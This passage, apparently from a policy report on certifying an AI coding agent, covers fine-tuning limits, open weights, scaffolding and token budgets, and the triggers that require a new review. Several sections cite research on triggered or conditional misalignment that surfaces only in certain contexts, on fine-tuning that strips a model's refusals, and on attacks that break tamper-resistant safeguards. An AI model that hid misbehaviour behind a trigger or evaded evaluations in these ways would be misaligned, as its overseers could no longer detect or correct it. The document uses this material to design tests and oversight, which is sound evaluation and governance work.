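Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's score on ability *i*, and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. Comparing these scores suits the legal question of whether a model is new, because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. It suits a safety review less well, because a misaligned model may keep all its abilities and differ only in what it tends to do with them. The researchers recognise this and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave it for future work.

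They also consider comparing the two models answer by answer. One simple measure of this kind is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Suppose the original agent and the retailer's version each answer 90 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. Their scores are identical, but they are both right or both wrong on only 84 per cent of the questions. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, so κ is about 0.11. The two versions make almost unrelated mistakes, and the January results are a poor guide to where the new one will fail.

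Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure because they regard that as a policy decision. Whatever the threshold, the developer should compare each version with the network the reviewer approved rather than with the customer's previous version. Otherwise, ten small changes could each pass but add up to a large one.

A fixed test set is good at finding large changes. If 20 per cent of answers are misaligned, 100 questions will almost certainly reveal it. Detecting rare errors takes far more questions. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the agent's rate of damaging errors from 2 to 4 per 1,000 tasks, and the developer blocks any version that makes 16 or more such errors in 5,000 tasks. The developer would catch the worse version about 84 per cent of the time and wrongly block an unchanged one about 5 per cent of the time. Assuming each task costs $1 to run, the test would cost $5,000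 for a training job that cost $21. Customers would probably fine-tune less often if they had to pay for the test, which is acceptable for a coding agent, but a small firm might be priced out.

Some changes will escape even a large test set. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request, and the broader misalignment then also appeared mainly with the trigger. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, describes how common interventions can hide the problem so that it appears only in certain contexts. The tests should therefore include questions in the customer's format, since a version trained on the retailer's templates may misbehave only when a request uses them.

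The choice of test questions also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how it would score on each question afterwards. If that holds up, a developer could choose the most revealing questions in advance. It should also keep some of them secret, because a customer could train on any it knows.

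### Open weights: a scope nobody can gate

If the invented developer published the weights, it could still write a scope, but it could no longer refuse a request, count a customer's tasks or switch off a version. Anyone could delete the filter, connect any tool and let the agent run for a week. Fine-tuning can remove the model's own tendency to refuse, and the developer wouldn't know. The Commission has been able to restrict access to models since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but it can't reach copies people have already downloaded.

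Open models also limit what a scope on a closed model can achieve. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate is more than a year old and uses a general index of ability, so the gap in hacking, for example, could be quite different. But if the lag is a matter of months, keeping a dangerous ability behind identity checks delays wider access to it by only months. That delay can still be very useful if defenders use it to repair their systems.

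Defenders of open release can reply that many users can be held legally accountable. A hospital group or a bank has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, and will usually respect a licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses and still count as open-source, but not if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use. A licence for web programming only probably wouldn't count either, and the developer of a smaller model would then lose its exemption from some documentation duties. Models with systemic risk don't get that exemption.

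Hosting platforms can also restrict access. Hugging Face, for instance, lets publishers ask users to accept conditions before downloading, and it can remove a model. The guidelines also accept user verification if it doesn't discriminate unfairly. These measures stop working once one person shares a copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them online within about a week.

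Open weights do have one advantage for certification. The bank can keep the exact file that a reviewer tested, so it doesn't have to trust the developer not to alter the network. It can prove the file is the same with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. An honest deployer could therefore hold a certificate for its own system, with its own limits on tools and autonomy.

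A certificate for the open model itself has to assume that someone will modify it in the worst possible way. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged that they still fell below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test, but its result holds only until someone finds a better way to fine-tune the models.

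### Models that resist modification

Developers could also try to make a network hard to retrain for harmful uses. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed simulating hostile fine-tuning during training so that the safeguards would withstand it. Other researchers then broke the protection with modest changes to the attack, such as different training settings.

A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. By the formula above, that much training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly the same as the customer's job in the worked example. A determined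 attacker could use much more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the protection.

This approach wouldn't help much with the coding agent. A network trained without examples of security holes can't easily write hacking tools, but it can't find or repair the holes either.

### A fine-tuning limit for the coding agent

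For the invented agent, the limit might read:

- The weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Publishing them, or giving a customer a copy, ends the certificate.
- Customers may fine-tune only through the developer's service, on code they own. The developer scans the data for security holes, and keeps the data and a record of the job for a year.
- Every job, whatever its size, creates a new version with its own number. Nobody may use it until it has passed the tests.
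- The developer asks each version 1,000 questions unrelated to programming, half of them in the customer's own request format. A person reads every answer that an automated judge flags, and more than five seriously harmful answers block the version.
- Each version also does 5,000 coding tasks, and 16 or more damaging errors block it.
- The developer compares every version with the network approved in January. If κ falls below 0.6, a reviewer looks at the differences before anyone uses the version.
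- Fine-tuned versions keep the same limits on uses, users, tools and autonomy.
- Approval of a version lapses after a year, or earlier if the developer replaces the underlying network.

The threshold of 0.6 is a guess. The developer should run a few dozen harmless jobs first and see how far κ normally falls.

The retailer's ten-year archive would probably fail the scan. Programmers there could instead train the agent on 2,000 recent changes that colleagues have checked. Or they could give the agent the company's style guide to read with each task, which leaves the weights unchanged and may well be enough.

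## Limiting scaffolding and inference compute

A customer can get more out of the network without fine-tuning it, either by writing better software around it or by letting it use more computing power on each task. The bank's overnight loop in the invented example does a little of both. The network stays as the reviewer approved it, but the reviewer's results may no longer accurately reflect what it can do.

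### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People can solve all the games, and players score higher if they use fewer moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

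With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and replace older parts of the conversation with a summary (*compaction*). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

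| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the adapter.

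ARC Prize treats the two figures as measuring different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is the fair way to compare models. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site was among those that mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent from the adapter with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's score.

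OpenAI had explained the mechanism five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

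Both features are settings on OpenAI's ordinary API. A customer could turn them on in an afternoon.

### What a scaffold does, step by step

A model starts each request with only its training and whatever the request contains. The scaffold supplies most of what looks like memory or persistence. Suppose a programmer asks the hypothetical coding agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The scaffold would do roughly this:

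1. It sends the model the request, the standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. It runs each command that the model writes, such as a search for the login code, and sends back the output.
3. It shortens the conversation before it outgrows the *context window*, the most text the model can take in at once.
4. It runs the tests, and if they fail it sends back the errors or starts a fresh attempt.

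A more elaborate scaffold may also start helper copies of the model. Triframe is one of the two scaffolds METR uses for most of its measurements. Before every action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. In ReAct, the other main scaffold, the model acts, looks at the result and repeats.

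More elaborate scaffolds don't reliably perform better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that, for the two models tested, Claude Code and Codex, both polished coding products, did not beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes offered further help although no user was present, probably because people normally watch that product work.

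These results are consistent if the large gains come from fixing a bad scaffold. ARC Prize's standard harness did not let the models see their earlier reasoning, whereas METR compared scaffolds that already worked well for software tasks. But I would not rely on this pattern holding for the next model, and a reviewer has no simple way to tell beforehand whether a scaffold is limiting a model's performance.

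### More computing power for the same model

*Inference compute* is the computation a model spends when people use it, and evaluators usually count it in tokens, including those the model reads, writes and uses for reasoning. An agent can spend extra tokens on one long attempt, which gives it time to explore and correct mistakes, or on many separate attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

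1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The extra attempts are only useful if someone can recognise the successful one.

AI models are much better at hacking when they can use more tokens. In one study of simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the operator needed no particular technical skill. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

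Evaluators often set much lower caps. AISI itself capped its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could handle. Such a cap is sensible for comparing models, but a certificate based on it would understate what a customer with a larger token budget could do with the model.

Other kinds of work gain less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' results at the usual published budgets with their results at much larger ones, on five benchmarks outside hacking. All the models used the same simple scaffold, could submit answers repeatedly, and attempted each task five times under each condition.

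| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

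The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent, so a cap inside that range would affect the coding agent.

Feedback also affects how much repeated submissions help. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, which overstates the performance of a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it. A coding agent gets some real feedback because it can run the customer's tests.

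Those tests can mislead it too. Suppose that on a hard task the invented agent has a 2 per cent chance of writing a correct change, a 2 per cent chance of writing a faulty one that passes the tests, and otherwise fails them. After one attempt, the programmer nearly always sees a failure. If the bank's loop makes up to 50 attempts, it produces a passing change about 87 per cent of the time. This makes the agent look far more able, but half of those passing changes are faulty.

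### Is the curve still rising?

A reviewer can check whether a test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the budget as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate in per cent and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is under 1. Suppose the coding agent completes 20 per cent of hacking tasks with 5 million tokens and 23 per cent with 10 million. Then g is about 10, and if the trend holds the agent would complete about 33 per cent with 100 million.

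Measuring directly what a model can do with a large token budget is expensive. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 100 hacking tasks with five attempts each would cost $2,500 at 5 million tokens an attempt, $25,000 at 50 million and $250,000 at 500 million. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but its method isn't ready. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a budget that was sufficient for one model may be too small for its successor. As tokens get cheaper, ordinary customers can afford budgets that only a well-funded attacker could pay for at the time of the review.

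### Converting the gain into training compute

Researchers had tried to put a single number on such gains before most of today's agents existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at techniques that people apply after a model's main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways to choose among several answers. For each, they estimated the *compute-equivalent gain*:

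CEG = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the training computation that would have been needed to get the same improvement without the technique. In one example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the best. Together they beat a model trained with 26 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 26. Answering took about 200 times as much computation as before.

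Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark, at about 80 times the usual cost per answer. When a technique needed further training, the training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

The measure is rough. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, and some of those researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favored their technique. One estimate, for mathematics, was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausible. They also warned that the measure breaks down for agents, because no amount of training lets a bare model browse the web or run code. Later evaluators mostly compare results directly at different budgets, as AISI does, or between scaffolds, as METR does. METR's finding is a useful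 check on the 2023 figures because it suggests that a new scaffold may add almost nothing to one that already works.

The idea still shows a gap in the law, because the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as the European Commission describes it, counts only training compute. A scaffold with a gain of 10 could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁵, at least on one benchmark, without changing the model's legal status.

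### Who could notice a new scaffold

As with tools, the deployer knows about a new scaffold, while the developer sees only the requests and has to guess what produced them.

A developer can sometimes make a good guess about whether a customer is using an outside harness. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside harnesses that posed as Claude Code to get its cheaper subscription prices, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee complained that these tools created unusual traffic without the usage data Claude Code normally sends. But he also confirmed that customers could connect through the paid API, and the maker of one blocked tool, OpenCode, quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions. By May Anthropic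 had readmitted outside agent tools to its paid plans, with a separate monthly credit for their use (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)). Anthropic was protecting its prices and its support staff, and customers who pay by the token don't threaten either. The hypothetical developer sells its agent through an API, so it would have to give up some business to be as strict.

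Developers can still infer a good deal about scaffolding from request patterns. Twenty requests that start with the same words within a minute suggest parallel attempts. Requests arriving at an even pace all night suggest a loop, and a long summary at the start of a request suggests compaction. Customers can disguise any of these patterns, though few have a reason to unless the developer penalises them.

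Token totals are of limited use because a large run can be a small share of them. Suppose 200 programmers at the retailer each give the agent 20 tasks a day, and each task uses 500,000 tokens. The retailer then uses 2 billion tokens a day, and a single run of 50 million is 2.5 per cent of that. A rate limit of 100,000 tokens a minute wouldn't stop the run either, because the bank could finish it overnight in a little over eight hours.

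Token caps also won't catch a better scaffold that uses fewer tokens. Astra did far better in the adapter while using about half the tokens, so a developer who watched only for heavy use would have flagged the weaker setup. A sudden fall in tokens per finished task warrants follow-up as much as a rise does.

### Testing with the strongest scaffold instead

A developer that can't see its customers' scaffolds could test the model before release with the best scaffold available, so that customers are unlikely to exceed the result. This is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the full range of what it can do. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess systemic risk, which may require them to adjust the computing power, scaffold and tools, and to fine-tune the model. Their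 elicitation must at least match what relevant malicious users could do, and the scaffolds and tools that the signatories expect in ordinary use. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and a company can show that it meets the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). The requirement also applies only to systemic risks, which don't include a coding agent sometimes deleting a retailer's orders.

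Developers' published practice was uneven in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight of them against the Code's wording. Three reported elicitation methods:

- Anthropic varied the token limits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in hacking tests, used scaffolds that reset and summarised long runs, and tested versions of the model without the usual refusals on weapons questions.
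- OpenAI allowed GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at some hacking challenges. It also described custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but didn't specify which tests used them.
- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in hacking tests and used scaffolds with reflection loops.

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was "Not Mentioned". This describes only their reports, and some of the companies may have done more than they published. The models are also a year or more old.

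A thorough test at release can become inadequate because other people will write better scaffolds, and some of the improvement may come from the model itself. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, Astra wrote its own maze solver, then a combat solver for the same game, and for longer runs it built small software libraries. Testers can also elicit a model's abilities badly without knowing it. OpenAI investigated Sol's puzzle scores because they seemed implausibly low, but a developer has much less reason to suspect a low score on a test of dangerous hacking.

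Davidson and colleagues recommend a *safety buffer*, which means acting before the measured ability reaches the level that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. The size of the buffer is hard to choose. One large enough to cover a threefold rise, like Sol's, would restrict many models that never come near the level of concern, while a smaller one might fail as soon as someone found a better setting. For severe risks, the larger buffer seems worth the extra restrictions.

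Testing a coding agent with the strongest scaffold gives reviewers a wrong estimate of the ordinary mistakes it will make. A customer with a crude loop will get worse work than the reviewer saw, and a customer whose loop retries 50 times may get mistakes that the reviewer never saw. The agent therefore needs a test with a strong scaffold to find out what it could do if misused, and a limit on the scaffold for all other customers.

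### A scaffold and compute limit for the coding agent

Suppose the largest January task used 5 million tokens, which is about what 120 actions would take if the model reads 40,000 tokens at each one. The limit for the invented agent might read:

- Customers use the agent only through the developer's scaffold, in the version the reviewer tested. The settings for retained reasoning and compaction stay as they were in January.
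- The scaffold issues a key for each task, and the API refuses requests without one. A key expires after 5 million tokens, including those that helper agents use, and the agent then stops and shows its unfinished work.
- The agent may attempt a task three times. The programmer who checks the result sees how many attempts came before it.
- The developer looks for tasks that start with nearly the same request, and asks the customer about any that appear more than ten times in a week.
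- The developer reports the typical number of tokens per accepted change each month. If a customer's figure doubles or halves, the developer finds out why.
- The reviewer tests the agent's hacking ability separately, with 50 million tokens per attempt and the strongest scaffold it can find, and records the slope at the end of the budget.

Customers will lose some capability under the 5 million cap, since agents solve more software tasks with 10 million. A customer that regularly reaches the cap could ask the reviewer to test a higher one.

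The bank's own loop would stop working on the first night because its requests would not include a key. If the bank wants to keep the loop, the reviewer should run it as the bank does, including retries, and have a programmer check every change that passes the tests.

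## Deciding which changes need a new review

The six limits written for the invented agent define what customers may do with it, but not how much of the January review a reviewer has to repeat when a customer wants to do more or the developer changes the product. Repeating the whole review each time would cost too much, but if none of it were repeated, customers would be relying on tests of an outdated version. Lawmakers and AI companies have already written triggers for new reviews of general-purpose models, though they designed them for catastrophic risks rather than for harms like the deletion of a retailer's orders.

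### The EU's light tests and full assessments

The most detailed triggers are in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers models with systemic risk. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the underlying AI Act duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

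Signatories run light tests throughout a model's life. They may automate these tests and don't have to meet the Code's standard for full evaluations when running them. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in the safety framework it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Measure 1.2 of the Code lists six things that a trigger point can depend on but gives no numbers, so the examples below are invented.

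| What the trigger depends on | Possible trigger for the invented developer |
|---|---|
| Time | Every three months |
| Training compute | Each doubling of the compute spent on the network |
| Development stage | Before the developer's own staff start using it |
| User access | When the number of customers passes 500, then 5,000 |
| Inference compute | When the token cap for a task doubles |
| Affordances (what the surrounding system lets the model do) | Before the agent gets a web browser |

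If the light tests, monitoring or a serious incident raise concerns, the developer widens its tests or carries out a full assessment. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

A full assessment is compulsory before the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must repeat it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples:

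- A condition that the developer itself listed in advance as fatal to its argument has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through more training, extra tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
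- The original tests turn out to be a poor guide, or much better ones now exist.

When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the reason for a new assessment is something else, such as customers' behaviour, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out. In both cases it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so recertification is often only partial. The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

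The first example is the closest the Code comes to defining an operating scope. Developers must write down the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their safety argument would no longer hold. The hypothetical developer could write "customers run the agent unsupervised for more than 40 minutes", and the bank's overnight loop would then be grounds for reassessment.

The other examples depend on the word "materially", which leaves as much room for disagreement as the California commission's test for changes to a robotaxi safety plan. A developer may also have to test a change to find out whether it needed testing, so the fixed points for light tests are useful. A bigger limit is that these rules cover only systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber-attacks, so the Code would not apply if the bank's loop only produced worse banking software.

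### State laws that leave the threshold to developers

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. It requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The report must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, broadly meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

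The published uses and restrictions are a rough version of an operating scope, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides. It must also comply with that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. So a developer could choose a very high threshold and would then be bound by it. It could later raise the threshold further without anyone's permission, as long as it explained why in public.

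*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies, because they have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Letting developers define which changes need a new review is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows the right threshold, because a few years of published definitions would show which ones work. But a developer saves money and time with a loose definition, and if that definition never triggers a review, it produces no evidence that one was needed.

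New York's amending bill copied the rule almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version it replaced, also published by the New York State Senate, was more demanding. It required a developer to describe how its tests covered the possibility that someone would modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. The invented agent's customers could use these methods to take it beyond what the January tests covered, even with the same network.

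Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also leaves the definition to the developer. Its engrossed text adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor would report whether the developer had followed the law and its own framework. This should catch a developer that ignores its definition, but probably not one whose definition is too loose.

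None of the three laws requires a new report when only the use changes. If the retailer connects the invented agent to live servers, no new report is due because the model is the same. On a plain reading, the developer could even drop a restriction from its terms of service without publishing a new report until it next released a modified model. Before SB 53 passed, Carnegie Endowment (2025) objected to regulating models in general, because the abilities and risks of powerful systems come increasingly from their scaffolding and the computing power that runs them. It also objected to regulating uses, because this raises costs for customers and discourages them from adopting AI.

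### How company triggers changed

AI companies wrote their own triggers before these laws existed. The early ones were numerical and based on *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | 2026: regular Risk Reports |
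| OpenAI | 2023 draft: every doubling of effective compute | 2025: a list of covered systems and changes |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: new models, and versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the older approach as a set of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of ability. The second version of the policy, from 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month trigger with six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Under that version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the stricter safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing more.

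Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect in February 2026 and relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each report covers the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic's board and the independent trust that helps choose it must approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to dangers that would exist anyway. An outside reviewer examines a report only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI considers a very high bar, and Anthropic has also redacted the report significantly. In April, version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) described this as a minor edit.

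Outsiders can check more easily whether a report has appeared on time than whether effective compute has quadrupled, since the companies rarely publish compute figures. But under a fixed schedule, a sudden jump in training is no longer guaranteed to bring the next test forward.

OpenAI went furthest towards covering changes that do not alter the network itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and required safeguards before deployment for any covered system that reached High. Covered systems include new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as offering fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI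 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described reviews at each stage from research to employee use to release. In each review, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access". This would have been the right test for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were never on sale. It is less useful in the invented case, where the retailer and the bank expand their use after release.

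The EU Code covers changes in use most explicitly, and OpenAI's 2025 list covers changes in use that the developer makes itself. The state laws and Google DeepMind's rule apply to changes in the model. Anthropic's reports could cover either kind of change, but only at the next publication and only for the severe risks that the policy covers.

### How thresholds, calendars and change plans fail

*Thresholds.* A threshold lets through any change that stays below it, however many there are. Suppose the invented developer must ask for a review whenever an update raises the rate of damaging errors by more than 10 per cent. It makes 12 monthly updates, and each raises the rate by 8 per cent. No update triggers a review, but the rate goes from 2 per 1,000 tasks to

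2 × 1.08¹² ≈ 5.

The usual remedy is to compare each version with the last one that had a full review. The second update would then trigger a review, because the total rise would be nearly 17 per cent. California's rule for driverless cars does this by comparing a new top speed with the approved one. The EU Code lets developers disregard minor gains in ability over a reference model, and these gains could add up if each release became the reference for the next. The Code partly prevents this by requiring any reference model released since its publication to have had a full assessment of its own.

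Comparing a system with its last review helps only if the difference is measurable. In a test of 5,000 tasks, an 8 per cent rise in damaging errors means about 11 instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A rule that also requires a full test after every tenth update would not have this problem.

Reviews on a fixed schedule catch changes that nobody decided to make, such as a gradual shift in who the users are, and changes outside the product, such as a new technique for tricking agents. But they usually come late. If changes happen at random times and reviews take place every six months, the average wait for a review is three months. Suppose one customer runs 20,000 tasks a month and an expansion raises its damaging errors from 2 to 10 per 1,000 tasks. The customer would have about 480 extra errors on average before the next review, and 960 if it expanded the day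 after the last one.

*Change plans.* The developer and the reviewer can also agree on some changes in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices that use AI. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the modifications it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that keep learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and the first assessment covered them.

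A plan suits routine edits, like the weekly changes to the invented agent's standing instructions, but it can't cover what nobody foresaw. A plan that allowed fine-tuning on customers' code in 2024 would probably not have included a test for whether the model had started to recommend enslaving humans. A plan vague enough to cover such surprises would permit any change. Planned changes that are each safe alone can also be unsafe in combination, for instance a newer network and a longer run.

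The three designs have different weaknesses, so a scope can use all of them. The EU's combination of light tests and full assessments also controls the cost. Suppose the invented developer makes 60 changes a year, a light test costs $5,000 and a full review costs $100,000. Fully reviewing every change would cost $6 million, while 60 light tests that lead to six full reviews would cost $900,000. This approach depends on the light tests catching the changes that need a full review, so the reviewer should occasionally fully review a change that passed.

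### Widening the scope as evidence arrives

All of those triggers start from a product that people are already using and look for changes large enough to stop. Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu, in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023), start from the other end. They were writing about machines such as self-driving cars, which have to work in surroundings that no one can fully specify beforehand. Instead of passing one fixed set of tests, a system gets permission for certain pairs of use and context, and regulators revise the set of pairs as they learn more. In symbols, if U is the set of possible uses and C the set of contexts, the certificate at time *t* is a set of pairs

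Pₜ ⊆ U × C.

A pair is added to the set when there is enough evidence for it and removed if later evidence counts against it. California has done something like this by enlarging Waymo's map in steps and then removing the freeways from it.

Three uses (web pages, database changes and installing new releases) and four contexts (a copy with a programmer watching, a copy overnight, a replica of the live servers, and the live servers) give 12 pairs for the invented agent. The January tests provide fairly strong evidence for web pages in a watched copy, with 950 tasks, and rather weak evidence for database changes there, with 50. They provide no evidence for the other ten pairs.

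Suppose the retailer wants the agent to install releases on its live servers, and the reviewer will accept at most one failure that takes the shop offline per 1,000 installations. The agent would first work on the replica. If it installed 3,000 releases there without such a failure, the reviewer could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate on the replica was below one in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The agent might then work on the live servers at night, with an engineer ready to reverse each installation.

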